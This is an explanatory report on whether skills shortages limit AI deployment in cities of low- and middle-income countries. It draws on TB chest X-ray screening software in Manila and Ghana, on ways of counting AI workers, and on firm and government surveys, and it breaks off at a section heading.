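# Skills shortages and the deployment of AI in the cities of developing countries

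## The work an AI system needs, from design to audit

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for software that learns patterns from examples and applies them to new cases, for instance to flag a suspicious tax return or draft a letter. Hospitals, city governments and firms in low- and middle-income countries now use AI, and most of them buy or adapt software made by companies elsewhere. They still need people to choose the software, fit it to local records, keep it running and find out whether it works. A skills shortage exists when employers cannot find, afford or keep people who can do this work.

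A developing urban economy consists of the firms, public bodies and workers of a city in a low- or middle-income country, such as Lagos, Manila or São Paulo. The three kinds of AI work there are building, operating and auditing. Building means making or adapting a system, operating means running and repairing it, and auditing means checking it from outside the team that runs it. Even a hospital that buys a finished product, such as software that reads chest X-rays, needs all three.

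### Chest X-ray software, from purchase to the third year

Tuberculosis (TB) often shows on a chest X-ray before the patient feels ill, but somebody has to read the image. Low- and middle-income countries have 1.9 radiologists per million people, against 97.9 in high-income countries, according to Vijayan, Nair and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial intelligence-assisted chest X-ray for tuberculosis case finding*. They work for Qure.ai, an Indian company that sells AI software for reading these X-rays. Such software gives each image a score, commonly from 0 to 100, and a coloured map of the suspicious areas. Patients whose images score above a chosen threshold then have their sputum tested in a laboratory.

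Two programmes give a fairly full picture of the people involved. In Tondo, a very crowded district of Manila, the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) added the software to a screening truck in late 2022 and kept detailed records of its first year. Ghana installed 52 X-ray systems with similar software between 2016 and 2018, most of them in hospitals, so its experience covers the later years of use.

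Before a purchase, someone who knows the service, perhaps the head of a hospital's TB clinic, has to specify who will come for screening, which test follows, and how many tests the laboratory can run. The World Bank's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses the term "product management" for the skill of turning users' needs into technical requirements. Needs can also change before the equipment arrives. Ghana's health ministry asked for its digital X-ray machines in 2009, and by the time they arrived, a rapid molecular test, GeneXpert, was replacing the microscope as the country's main TB test. *A mixed-method evaluation of the impact of introducing 52 digital X-ray systems* (Bakker, Krugu and colleagues, 2026) found that facilities followed several different screening procedures and used the machines more for other parts of the body than for chests, which presumably benefited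 patients but was not the purpose of the purchase.

Next, an IT officer or systems integrator connects the data. Each image takes up roughly 10 to 30 megabytes, so a weak internet connection may force the hospital to run the software on a local device. A practical guide from the Stop TB Partnership, an international alliance against tuberculosis, warns that some X-ray manufacturers also forbid other companies' software on their computers. In Manila the software was easy to install, but staff interviewed by Phillips, Galvan and colleagues (2026) for *Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding* said that deciding where to store the images, and under which confidentiality rules, required outside experts. Ghana planned a network through which radiologists in regional hospitals would read images from smaller hospitals. Bakker and colleagues found no evidence that it ever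 worked. The radiologists received no pay for the extra work, the TB programme did not pay for the internet bundles, and the connections were poor.

A finished product still needs testing on local cases before routine use, and this testing is part of the build work. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Manila team did it. Before the software arrived, radiologists had referred 224 of 641 people, about 35%, to the laboratory. The team ran the same 641 images through the software, ranked the scores from highest to lowest and found that the 224th was 27.03. A threshold of 27.03 would therefore refer as many people as the radiologists had. The team chose a slightly lower threshold, 25, to miss fewer cases.

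The laboratory could take only 30 such referrals a day from a site that screened up to 87 people, which is again about 35%. In the first two weeks the software referred 37.5%, so the team raised the threshold to 28. About eight months later they raised it to 32, and referrals fell to 24.7%. During this time the programme also bought two more GeneXpert machines and hired two technicians. The mathematics is not hard, but it needs an epidemiologist or data analyst who knows the laboratory's limits and understands that equal referral rates do not mean that the software and the radiologists pick the same people. Staff in Manila noticed that the two gave different results for some patients, and some staff wanted the power to overrule the software.

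Trainers therefore have to teach users more than how to operate the software. An MSF radiologist and a radiographer (the technician who takes the images) trained at the software maker's headquarters in the Netherlands, then spent three weeks in Tondo teaching colleagues on the job. Users found the interface simple. They had more trouble when two images with nearly equal scores had very different colour maps, or when a radiologist had to write a report on a flagged image that looked normal. One radiologist admitted to sometimes ticking the software's finding anyway. Settling such questions takes a senior clinician, not a vendor's demonstrator. Training also doesn't last without reinforcement. Ghana's project trained 759 health workers, yet 40% of those Bakker and colleagues interviewed in late 2022 were unsure of the threshold, and their answers ranged from 40 to 95.

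Radiographers, biomedical engineers and IT staff run the systems day to day and deal with faults. Of the 26 Ghanaian systems in the sample, 23 were in use, one was temporarily out of order and two had no operator. Those two sites lacked staff with an ordinary hospital skill that long predates AI. Under national law, only radiographers, who were scarce, could operate the machines until the health authorities and the radiographers' society agreed to train biomedical engineers and medical physicists as well.

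An AI system can also lose accuracy while appearing to work. This loss is called drift when it happens because the data or conditions have moved away from those the system was made for. A different mix of patients or a new X-ray machine can cause it; the Manila staff warned that a threshold set on one model of machine does not carry over to another. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, a British article, suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the images that the software has passed as normal. Tondo is an example of why this check is needed. Once the software was in place, radiologists there read only the images above the threshold, and people below it who had no symptoms went home. If the software missed a case among them, nobody could tell from the screening records.

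Radiologists have to spend time reading such a sample, although the hospital bought the software to save their time. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, has had a dedicated team since 2019, which has released 17 imaging algorithms and now monitors them. Few city hospitals in poorer countries could do the same. Most are more likely to rely on a mixture of informal complaints and occasional reviews of old cases, which *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes as frequent practice.

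A software update can abruptly change an AI system's results. Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, ran two versions of one product on 2,708 X-rays from Ho Chi Minh City. The newer version gave higher scores to both sick and healthy people. At the old threshold, it would have sent 2,138 people for testing and found 270 cases, compared with 1,568 people and 253 cases for the older version, a difference of 570 tests and 17 cases. A new threshold brought the number of tests back to within about 4% of the old figure. Radiologists had already judged most of these images suspicious, so the increase in ordinary screening could be larger or smaller. Still, thresholds clearly need rechecking after an update, and Codlin and colleagues complain that developers give little guidance on this. Ghana's systems moved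 to a new software version in 2021, a year before so many health workers could not name the threshold. The two facts may well be related, though Bakker and colleagues do not connect them.

By the third year, someone also has to manage the supplier by asking what each update changed, following up on repairs and deciding whether to renew. Vendor lock-in is a buyer's inability to change supplier without losing data, settings or the service. A threshold of 28 on one product does not apply to another, so a hospital that switches must repeat its local testing, which it can do only if it still holds its own images. For this reason, the World Bank advises governments to make sure the model, the data and the interface can each be replaced separately.

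At handover, the supplier transfers a system's operation, documents and access rights to local staff. In Ghana, the manufacturer, Delft Imaging, made yearly maintenance visits until the project ended in February 2025, leaving upkeep to the Ghana Health Service. Bakker and colleagues expect the service to cope because its engineers had taken part in the visits. This is a forecast, since the interviews date from 2022, and Delft Imaging employs at least one of the authors.

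An auditor needs laboratory-confirmed local cases, some knowledge of statistics, access to the system and the freedom to publish a bad result. None of the people described so far qualifies, because each of them chose, tuned, taught or ran the system. Outsiders with the right skills are hard to find locally. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) reports that professional auditors of algorithms work mostly in a handful of rich countries. Codlin and colleagues come fairly close to the role because they were independent of the software's maker, although several belonged to the organisation that ran the screening.

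### Adopt, adapt, advance

How much of this work the hospital has to do depends on how it wants to use AI. The World Bank distinguishes three levels of AI use: adopting a product as sold, adapting it to local data and needs, and advancing AI by developing new frontier systems, the most capable of their time. Each level costs more than the one before, and the World Bank bases the choice on how ready an agency's data, staff and systems are.

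Adopting, adapting and advancing AI also require different staff. The World Bank regards product management as the critical gap for adopting AI, because an agency without staff who can specify requirements and test a vendor's claims risks overspending and depending on one supplier. Adapting AI also requires data engineers and systems integrators, who prepare local records, connect them to the tool and protect any sensitive data. Advancing AI requires infrastructure specialists and subject experts who can work with research scientists, as well as chips, data centres and very large training datasets.

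The X-ray case falls between the first two levels. A hospital that installs the software and keeps the factory threshold has adopted it. The Manila team changed only one number, but they needed local images, laboratory records and an epidemiologist to find it, so they had already begun to adapt the software. A hospital that wanted to read children's X-rays, for which the product has not been validated, would have to adapt it much further. It would need a large collection of children's images with confirmed diagnoses, and engineers to retrain the software on them. No city hospital needs to advance AI to screen for TB.

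### Why the work gathers in large cities

Specialists attract employers and investors, whose money attracts more specialists. The World Bank describes this cycle among leading AI firms in the San Francisco Bay Area, and a weaker version plausibly operates in Nairobi or Bangalore. Large cities have the universities that produce graduates and the banks, telecoms firms and ministries that hire them. Electricity and internet access also matter. According to the World Bank, nearly a third of schools in rural Sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity and more than two-thirds lack dependable internet. Counterpoint Research's *2026 AI Cities Index Africa* (2026) ranks Cape Town first and Johannesburg second on factors such as communications, data centres, university output and start-ups. The index covers only the continent's ten largest metropolitan areas, so it doesn't measure how far smaller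 towns lag. Evidence from Ghana's hospitals is more direct, though it concerns X-ray operators rather than AI specialists. They were especially hard to keep in rural areas.

The concentration of AI specialists in a city makes hiring easier for firms with money, but helps a public hospital much less. The data engineer who could connect the hospital's X-ray archive could also score loans for a bank or predict which customers will leave a telecoms firm. Foreign employers bid for the same people, and *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) notes that big technology companies in richer countries offer salaries and resources that local organisations struggle to match. Public bodies also have rigid job categories, slow recruitment and narrow pay scales, which the World Bank lists among the obstacles to hiring digital staff. A city can therefore have plenty of AI specialists while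 its main hospital has none. Training more specialists might not help, since the bank may hire them too.

### The claim about skills

The claim to test is that a lack of skills is the binding constraint on deploying AI in these cities, meaning that removing it would increase deployment more than removing any other obstacle, such as a lack of money, data or electricity. This is a stronger claim than saying that skilled people are scarce.

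Obstacles other than skills shortages could plausibly be the main one. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025) names four foundations for AI: connectivity, computing power, context (local languages and data) and competency. Only competency is about skills, and the list omits money, although all four foundations require it. The TB programmes show how hard the obstacles are to separate. In Manila, laboratory capacity limited referrals, and increasing it took both new machines and technicians to run them. In Ghana, there were radiologists for the remote-reading network, but nobody paid them for the extra work.

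The claim also depends on which people are said to be in short supply. The World Bank judges the shortage of digital talent in government to be real but often misdiagnosed, because public employers seldom need the frontier researchers they cannot afford. The X-ray software needed a radiographer, an IT officer, an epidemiologist, a clinician willing to teach and someone to argue with the supplier, almost none of whom would appear in a count of AI specialists.

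## Counting the people who can do the work

A planner who wants to know whether a city has enough people for AI work must first decide whom to count. Some of the staff the X-ray software in Manila and Ghana depends on, such as radiographers and doctors, belong to regulated professions, and a health ministry can usually count them from its registers. Data engineers, systems integrators and people who can retrain a model need no licence, so the planner has to estimate their number from degrees, online profiles, job advertisements, shared code and research papers.

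Some of these sources, such as LinkedIn profiles, measure a stock (the number of people available on a given date). Others, such as counts of university graduates, measure a flow (the number who arrive or leave over a period, usually a year). Job advertisements measure a flow of demand, although people often quote them as measures of supply.

The large international datasets report by country or region and give no headcount for Lagos, Nairobi, Bengaluru or São Paulo. Scaling a national figure down by population would undercount skilled people in cities, because advanced digital skills are more common there. *Competency*, the skills chapter of the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025*, reports that in the median lower-middle-income country, advanced digital skills such as programming are about 5.3 times as common among urban residents as among rural ones. If half the population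 is urban, the urban rate is about 1.7 times the national average, so an estimate based on that average would miss two in five skilled urban residents. The error is probably larger for a metropolis.

### Degrees and online profiles

Graduate numbers are the easiest to get, since universities publish them or will supply them on request, but they are weak evidence of what graduates can do. The World Bank cites a survey of African universities in which 40% had not updated their information and communication technology (ICT) curricula for more than five years, and 3% had never updated them. Fewer than 30% had specialised facilities for AI, data science or computer-aided design. Many computer science students in low-income countries cannot afford a computer to practise on. Graduate numbers also leave out self-taught programmers, people who trained on short courses, and graduates of other subjects,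 such as the epidemiologist who set the threshold in Manila.

Professional networks such as LinkedIn cover people of all ages and backgrounds, but only those with a profile. The World Bank analysed nearly 400 million career profiles worldwide and found that about 3% of workers with a bachelor's degree, and 6% of those with a master's, reported AI skills in June 2025. Nobody checks these claims. Workers in lower-middle-income countries reported skills in generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) more often than workers in rich countries did, which should make planners careful with these data. The World Bank attributes the difference mostly to sample bias, because in poorer countries a more elite part of the workforce uses LinkedIn.

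That bias can ruin an estimate. Suppose a city has 200,000 people on LinkedIn and 3% of them, or 6,000, list AI skills. Applying the same 3% to the city's whole workforce of 5 million would give 150,000. The 6,000 is at least a count of people who claim the skills, but the 150,000 is worthless as an estimate.

### Job advertisements

Job advertisements list a location, job title and skills, which makes them the most promising source for a single city. The World Bank uses data from Lightcast, a company that collects postings from the main job sites. Employers in India advertised about 230,000 jobs a year requiring AI skills, with little change between 2021 and 2024. Brazil had about 56,000 in 2024, nearly three times its 2021 level, and Indonesia's number also tripled. Brazil had more of these advertisements per person than India, roughly 26 per 100,000 people compared with 16.

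Many employers never advertise online, and Lightcast's data exclude informal and freelance work. Its searches rely on English and other European languages, so coverage of China and Viet Nam is very incomplete. The World Bank also suspects that better data collection explains part of the early rise in recorded demand for advanced digital skills. Online advertisements over-represent big cities and white-collar jobs, but this matters less to a planner in Lagos than to someone describing the whole of Nigeria.

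Employers may also ask for more than the work needs. Worldwide, 51% of AI vacancies in 2024 required at least a master's degree, compared with 27% of vacancies for other advanced digital skills. But the threshold work in Manila, for example, took only simple mathematics.

### Using AI and being able to change it

Counts of "AI skills" often combine people who can use a chatbot with those who can repair the system behind it. The World Bank divides digital skills into three levels. Basic skills cover email, simple apps and entry-level use of tools like ChatGPT. Intermediate skills cover business software and fitting AI tools into office work. Advanced skills include programming, data science, cybersecurity, and customising or developing AI models. In lower-middle-income countries, 21% of people have basic skills and fewer than 15% have intermediate skills. In rich countries, about one person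 in ten has advanced skills, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in low-income countries.

In a city hospital, a nurse with basic skills can operate the X-ray software, but only someone with advanced skills can rebuild the connection to the image archive when an update breaks it.

Vacancy figures for generative AI do a poor job of separating people who use these systems from people who can build or repair them. Vacancies rose ninefold worldwide from 2021 to 2024, and lower-middle-income countries had about 46,000 in 2024, four-fifths of them in India. The World Bank identified them by searching for terms that include "ChatGPT", "prompt engineering" and the names of model architectures. A vacancy for a marketing manager who drafts copy with ChatGPT therefore counts the same as one for an engineer who builds language models. ICT professionals account for around 60% of these vacancies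 in middle-income countries. If the same share applies in lower-middle-income countries, about 28,000 of the 46,000 vacancies would be for people who might be able to adapt or repair a system.

The World Bank's 2026 report distinguishes AI users from AI developers, but its headline measure combines them. On that measure, the share of jobs requiring AI skills in the first half of 2025 was more than five times as high in rich countries as in middle-income ones. Software developers, systems analysts and web developers made up 40% of such jobs in low- and middle-income countries in 2024. Management analysts and marketing professionals were also among the largest occupations.

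Course enrolments are an even looser measure of how many people can do the work. The online platform Coursera had recorded more than 8 million enrolments in generative AI courses by April 2025, but people may enrol in several courses or not finish the ones they start.

### Code, research papers and the GSMA's map

The World Bank's 2026 report counts "pushes", or uploads of changes, to AI projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. India had more pushes in 2025 than any rich country except the United States, and several other middle-income countries were not far behind rich ones. This is decent evidence that people in these countries can write AI software, but it is a poor guide to how many can, since a large population produces more pushes and one busy developer can make hundreds. The count also excludes work on other sites, which researchers in China often use,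 and can leave out people who keep a hospital's bought-in software running, since they may never upload anything.

The GSMA's *Talent Landscape Mapping & Pathways for the African AI/LLM Language Models Initiative* (2026) is the most ambitious attempt to combine such sources for Africa. The GSMA, an association of mobile phone operators, commissioned the study for a project to build language models for African languages. The researchers gathered job postings, academic publications and more than 27,000 GitHub repositories (folders that each hold one project's code), some dating back to 2009, then surveyed and interviewed experts. The acknowledgements credit eleven organisations and groups in nine countries with contributing evidence, including universities, start-ups and training academies.

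North Africa had about 37% of the AI job postings, West Africa 21%, Southern Africa 20% and East Africa 16%. South Africa, Morocco, Egypt, Nigeria and Kenya together had nearly two-thirds. However, more than 53% of the repositories were in West Africa. The GSMA concludes that the regions producing technical skill often differ from those where employers want it.

That may be right, but the comparison is unreliable. Nearly 64% of the repositories concern language technology, which could reflect volunteer work on African languages or the way a study about language models sorted its data. A repository may be the work of a large team or a student's abandoned exercise. The map contains no headcount, so it can't show how many data engineers live in Lagos.

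The expert survey is more useful for planning because it covered particular skills. Experts rated the importance and availability of each group of skills, and the researchers combined the two ratings to rank the gaps. Across the whole study, the priorities were evaluation and quality assurance, data engineering, practical deployment, governance, and the infrastructure for running models after launch. Most of this work involves operating and checking systems, and little of it appears on GitHub. At least two of the contributing organisations train AI workers, so they know the field well but have some incentive to report a shortage.

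Research papers are the last of the three datasets. According to the GSMA, African researchers published more than 5,300 AI papers in 2025, the most in any year it covered. Researchers in Nigeria, Morocco, Ghana, South Africa and Algeria published the most. Agbeyangi and Lukose (2026), in *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa*, put the continent's share of world AI research below 5%. They also note that African researchers are more likely to write with colleagues in Europe or Asia than with colleagues in neighbouring countries, so some of the people named on an "African" paper live elsewhere. Authorship data can help a planner find people who could teach or supervise, but it is little help in finding people who could maintain a hospital's software.

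For a city, surveying employers directly may give a better count than any international dataset. Agbeyangi and Lukose cite a 2025 mapping that found about 59 AI start-ups in Kenya, 57 in Nigeria and 63 in South Africa. Most of them connect existing models to their own products, which is the kind of adaptation work a hospital or city government needs. A planner in Nairobi could telephone all the Kenyan start-ups within a fortnight and ask how many people do this work.

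### What cybersecurity headcounts can and cannot tell a planner

Cybersecurity is probably the nearest field to AI with regular national headcounts, which come from ISC2, a membership organisation for security professionals. The most widely repeated figures for 2023 are 8,352 for Nigeria, 57,269 for South Africa and 482,985 for the United States. Nairametrics (2023), a Nigerian business news site, reported the first two as the number of cybersecurity professionals in each country. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (Gorsky, 2026) reported all three that way and called them the latest national estimates available.

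In the original study, ISC2 (2023), these figures are workforce gaps, meaning estimates of how many more professionals each country needs, not headcounts. The actual workforces were about three times as large. ISC2's *Employers Must Act Cybersecurity Workforce Growth Stalls as Skills Gaps Widen* (2024) gives newer national estimates.

| Country | Estimated gap, 2023 | Estimated workforce, 2023 | Estimated workforce, 2024 | 2024 workforce per 100,000 people |
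|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 8,352 | 25,574 | 25,620 | 11 |
| South Africa | 57,269 | 177,802 | 196,780 | 310 |
| Brazil | 231,927 | 749,479 | 752,407 | 355 |
| Mexico | 116,331 | 536,027 | 521,505 | 400 |
| United States | 482,985 | 1,338,507 | 1,298,804 | 380 |

The last column assumes populations of about 227 million for Nigeria, 63 million for South Africa, 212 million for Brazil, 131 million for Mexico and 340 million for the United States. Relative to population, Nigeria has very few security professionals, while South Africa, Brazil and Mexico are close to or above the United States.

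Planners should be cautious with ISC2's workforce estimates, which imply that Mexico has more security professionals per head than the United States and that South Africa has 28 times as many as Nigeria. ISC2 builds a careful estimate for the United States from its survey and official statistics, then uses it as a baseline for countries without reliable statistics. Nigeria and South Africa each supplied about 1% of the 14,865 respondents, or roughly 150 people. About a third of all respondents spent less than half their working week on security, so the headcount is well above the number of full-time specialists. For India, ISC2 published a workforce gap of 789,793 but no estimate of the workforce's size, because it lacked reliable sources.

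ISC2's estimate of the workforce gap is even less reliable. It takes the number of staff that organisations would like to have and subtracts the current workforce and the expected net number of newcomers. An organisation that wants more staff therefore adds to the gap even if it has no money to hire them. South Korea's gap rose by 78% between 2023 and 2024 while its workforce grew by 3%, which seems to reflect a change in what respondents wanted more than a change in the labour market.

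Such counts also go out of date at different speeds. South Africa's estimated workforce grew by 10.7% in one year and Nigeria's by 0.2%. If South Africa had kept up that pace, its 2023 figure would be about a quarter too low by 2026. ISC2 has also stopped estimating the gap. Its *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025) explains that respondents now consider a lack of skills more pressing than a lack of people. Counts of AI workers may have the same problem, since the number of people with a job title matters less if few of them can do what the job now requires.

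### People who leave, and people who stay but work for employers abroad

Emigration figures for AI specialists exist mainly for the most accomplished researchers. The World Bank's 2026 report uses data from Zeki, a company that tracks 658,000 leading AI authors and inventors outside China. In an average month between 2011 and 2024, about 200 more of these people left India than arrived. Brazil's net loss was 19 a month, and the United States had a net gain of 197. India's net loss comes to about 2,400 people a year, or roughly 5% of the 50,460 Zeki counted there in 2025. The rate was probably higher in earlier years, when India had fewer such people.

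Losses are heavier among the most elite AI researchers. In 2022, 7% of them came from India but almost none worked there, according to a tracker cited in the World Bank's skills chapter. A city hospital would suffer more from losing an ordinary data engineer than one of these researchers, but nobody seems to keep a good count of the engineers who leave.

The nearest substitute covers all highly skilled LinkedIn members. In 2022, 3.12 of them left Nigeria for each one who arrived. The ratio was 2.89 for India, 2.14 for South Africa, 2.08 for Brazil, 1.32 for Kenya and 1.13 for Indonesia. The World Bank calls these people "digital talent" in its summary, although the data include doctors and accountants as well as programmers. The ratios also don't show how many people moved. Still, the difference between Kenya and Nigeria is a good reason not to use one African country's emigration rate for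 another.

Remote work for foreign employers is harder to measure than emigration. A data engineer who lives in Nairobi and works online for a company in Berlin still has a Kenyan LinkedIn profile and uploads code from Kenya. This person does not appear as an emigrant in migration statistics. The Berlin job may never appear among Kenyan advertisements, and Lightcast's data exclude freelance work. The World Bank's figures therefore cannot show how many local specialists already work remotely for foreign employers, although such work could easily matter as much as emigration.

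Researchers can use a tracer survey, which contacts graduates some time after they finish their studies, to count those who can do the work. The survey should cover where graduates live, where their employers are, and what tasks they do at work, since the tasks help distinguish people who use AI from people who could repair it.

### From graduates to available workers

With those answers, a planner can estimate supply from graduate numbers. The number of new local workers each year is the number of graduates multiplied by the share who are ready for the job, the share of job-ready graduates who stay in the country, and the share of those remaining who take local jobs. The numbers that follow are invented.

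A city's universities produce 2,000 graduates a year in computing and related subjects. Of these, 30% are ready for the job, which leaves 600. If 60% of the 600 stay in the country, 360 remain. Half of them take local jobs, and the rest move to other cities or work remotely for foreign employers. The city gains 180 workers, or 9% of the graduates.

Each share has to describe the people left after the previous step. Able graduates probably find it easier to emigrate, so the share of all graduates who stay would overstate how many of those ready for the work stay. If 80% of all graduates stay but only 60% of the 300 who are ready do, using 80% would predict 240 workers instead of 180.

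The estimate is also uncertain. To measure readiness, the planner might give a random sample of 100 graduates a practical task, such as connecting a small database to an AI tool and finding a planted fault. If 30 of them passed, the usual margin of error would be about nine percentage points either way, and the final estimate could range from 126 to 234. The other two shares also have errors, which widen the range. If readiness is between 20% and 40%, the share staying is between 50% and 70%, and the share in local work is between 40% and 60%, the estimate could be anywhere from 80 to 336.

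The arithmetic is still useful for comparing remedies. Doubling the intake to 4,000 would yield 360 workers if nothing else changed, but crowded courses might well lower the share who are ready. With the same intake, raising readiness from 30% to 40% would yield 240 workers, as would persuading two-thirds of those who stay in the country to work locally, instead of half.

A planner also needs to know whether the number of people who can do the work is growing. Suppose 1,000 people do this work in the city, a fifth of them emigrate, retire or change occupation each year, and 180 others join. After one year the city has 980. At those rates the number would eventually settle at 900, where the yearly loss equals the 180 who join. Cutting the yearly loss from 20% to 15% would raise that level to 1,200.

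These totals cover every employer in the city. If banks, telecoms firms and start-ups hire nine out of ten of the new workers, the public sector gets 18 a year for all its hospitals, schools and offices.

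## Testing whether skills are what holds AI back

Even an accurate count of specialists cannot show whether more of them would lead to more AI. A city may have few data engineers because employers cannot find them, or because hardly anyone there wants to hire one. Development economists have a similar problem when they ask why a country stays poor, since it usually lacks good roads, schools, credit and courts all at once. Ricardo Hausmann, Bailey Klinger and Rodrigo Wagner wrote a manual for such cases, *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (2008). It gives four signs that a constraint is binding:

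1. The scarce thing has a high price.
2. When the constraint eases, the outcome improves noticeably.
3. People go out of their way to get around it.
4. Those who need the scarce thing least do best.

The manual illustrates the last sign with the Sahara, where camels thrive and hippopotamuses do not. A visitor could infer from the animals alone that water is scarce.

### Applying the tests to AI skills

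The price of a skill is roughly the extra pay employers offer for it. Suppose, with invented figures, that employers in Nairobi pay data engineers $1,800 a month and other graduates of similar age and education $1,200, a premium of 50%. If the premium in Warsaw is 20%, data engineers are probably scarcer in Nairobi relative to demand. But some of that demand may come from abroad, because a Berlin company that hires remotely also pushes up pay in Nairobi. A low premium is more informative. If a city has few data engineers and they earn little more than other graduates, employers there do not want many of them.

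The vacancy counts for India and Brazil don't help here because they leave out pay. Prices for internet access are clearer. According to the World Bank's 2026 report, a basic fixed broadband subscription in low-income countries costs 29% of average monthly income, about 30 times the share in rich countries. That keeps many households offline, but it would be a minor expense for a firm that can afford a data engineer.

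A researcher could test whether easing a skills shortage increases deployment by comparing hospitals that gain a specialist with similar hospitals that do not. Good experiments of this kind are hard to find. The World Bank cites a randomised trial in Pakistan in which AI training made deputy ministers more likely to allocate funds to digitalisation, and increased support for AI among subordinates who had received no training. But the trainees were senior officials, not engineers, so the trial is better evidence for the importance of leadership than of technical skill.

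Firms' use of AI has also grown faster than most cities could plausibly have trained or attracted specialists. In June 2025 the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies, surveyed more than 2,200 firms in over 85 countries, and about 40% used AI, according to the World Bank's *How AI travels*. *Most emerging-market firms in an IFC survey use AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports 71% for a newer survey of 1,666 firms. The two samples may differ, and both consist largely of firms backed by venture capital or private equity. Even so, a lack of specialists probably wasn't what kept most of these firms from starting to use AI, although most users in the newer survey had not got beyond experiments or limited use.

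Employers short of a skill can bring in consultants, hire abroad, train their own staff, pay the supplier to run the system or use AI tools in place of specialists. The X-ray team in Manila, for example, sent staff to the Netherlands for training. But people work around other obstacles too. In a survey of 560 judicial workers in 96 countries, cited by the World Bank, 44% had used AI at work and only 9% had received guidance on it. In early 2026, a third of government digital agencies in lower-middle-income economies and none in low-income economies had organisation-wide licences for generative AI. An official who uses a free chatbot without permission is getting around the employer's rules or budget, and evidently has enough skill to start using it.

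The cost of a workaround is better evidence of which constraint is binding than its existence, which is weak evidence. For example, a hospital that pays a foreign consultant three times the local salary has shown how much the missing skill is worth to it.

The camel test, which checks whether firms that need fewer scarce skills do better than those that need more, is harder to apply. African Business' *AI Begins to Take Root in Emerging Market Firms* (2026) reports that 64% of digital firms in an IFC survey used AI, compared with 16% of traditional ones. Digital firms depend heavily on technical staff, so their higher use of AI would count against a skills constraint if they didn't already employ such staff. They also tend to have better data and connections than traditional manufacturers.

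It is fairer to compare different uses of AI. If a shortage of skills is holding AI back, uses that need few specialists should spread faster than those that need many. This seems to be happening in India. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* reports that about 23% of formal firms there use AI, compared with 43% in the United States, and that India is even further behind in advanced uses.

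However, shallow use is also common where specialists are more plentiful. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) describes a European Central Bank study of about 6,000 firms in 12 euro-area countries. Around 70% used AI, but only 7% called their use significant. Developing economies may be going through the same early stage with fewer resources. The evidence is fairly strong that a lack of skills is not the main barrier to trying AI, but much weaker on whether it is the main barrier to adapting it.

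### What firms say

The World Bank (2026) has also asked firms what holds them back. In March and April 2026, its interviewers telephoned 1,355 Indian firms that had already taken part in its main Enterprise Survey. Similar surveys covered 777 firms in Nigeria, 603 in Mexico, 360 each in Kenya and Thailand, and 358 in Jordan, with 392 in the United States for comparison. All were formal firms with at least five employees.

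Firms that did not use AI chose one main reason for not using it, and firms that did use it chose one main constraint on using it more. Across the six developing countries, lack of knowledge and high cost were the most common answers. "Lack of skilled workforce" is fourth of the seven reasons in the World Bank's chart, after concerns about privacy or security and before laws, lack of data and disappointing experience with AI. No reason accounts for more than about 30% of firms.

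This is probably the best direct evidence against the claim that skills are the binding constraint, but a firm that does not know what AI could do for it has had no reason to look for engineers, and so may not have discovered that they are scarce. The World Bank interprets "lack of knowledge" as missing information about products and suggests supplier directories and help matching suppliers with buyers. If that worked, some firms might report a skills shortage a year later.

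"Lack of knowledge" could also describe a skills problem. A manager who does not know what to ask a supplier for lacks product management skills, which the World Bank considers the most critical for adopting AI. Cost is ambiguous too, since the cost of an AI system includes specialists' salaries. Counting all these answers as skills problems could make skills the leading constraint, but the term would then cover problems that a directory of suppliers could solve as well as those that require someone with a master's degree.

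The averages also give every country the same weight, so Jordan's 358 firms count as much as India's 1,355. The Indian survey covers manufacturing, construction, trade, transport, hotels, information technology and professional services. It leaves out hospitals, which need data engineers, and banks, which compete to hire them. The survey therefore gives a planner in Bengaluru evidence about India's ordinary formal businesses, but not about the city's health service.

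Each firm's identification number links its telephone answers to the main survey, which covers finance and infrastructure. Researchers could therefore check whether firms with worse electricity supply or access to credit use less AI, whatever reason those firms give on the telephone.

### What governments say

Governments gave a different answer in the World Bank's AI and Data for Better Governance Survey, which asked respondents to rate how far each of eleven constraints limited their government's own use of AI. The survey had 65 responses from 58 countries by 17 June 2026, according to *Reproducibility package for World Development Report 2026* (Nayyar, Siddharth and colleagues, 2026). The published results on barriers draw on 57 economies: 12 low-income, 12 lower-middle-income, 16 upper-middle-income and 17 high-income.

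Data quality and availability was the most common barrier, with 77% of governments rating it moderate or major. More than six in ten said the same about a lack of talent to design and develop AI, and fewer said so about a lack of staff skills to use AI tools effectively. Data was also a common barrier outside rich countries, which make up nearly a third of the sample. Even if every rich country rated it a moderate or major barrier, roughly two-thirds of the other governments must have done so too.

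Part of the difference between firms and governments comes from the questions. A government could rate every constraint as major, whereas a firm had to choose one. The government list also separated developers from users, while firms had a single option for a skilled workforce. And the government respondents included digital agencies, whose staff know what AI is, so they were unlikely to name lack of knowledge as their main constraint.

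AI projects also differ in the data and skills they need. A shop can start using a chatbot without any records, but a tax office that wants to flag suspicious returns needs years of consistent, machine-readable returns and someone who can connect them. Governments also have trouble paying the market rate for that person, so developers seem scarcer to them than to a bank.

Most of the governments surveyed said that training and capacity building would do most to help them adopt AI responsibly. This is odd if data is the most common barrier. One explanation is that data problems are partly staff problems, since people have to clean and connect the records. Another is that training is easier to ask for than a reform that forces ministries to share their data. Both are probably partly true.

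Rich countries report similar difficulties. The OECD's *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government* finds that many government AI projects remain pilots, and lists skills gaps and access to good data among the common barriers. The presence of these barriers in Lagos therefore doesn't explain why Lagos uses less AI than London. To explain the difference, a researcher would have to show that the barriers are larger in Lagos or that they limit AI use more there.

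### Surveys by companies that sell software

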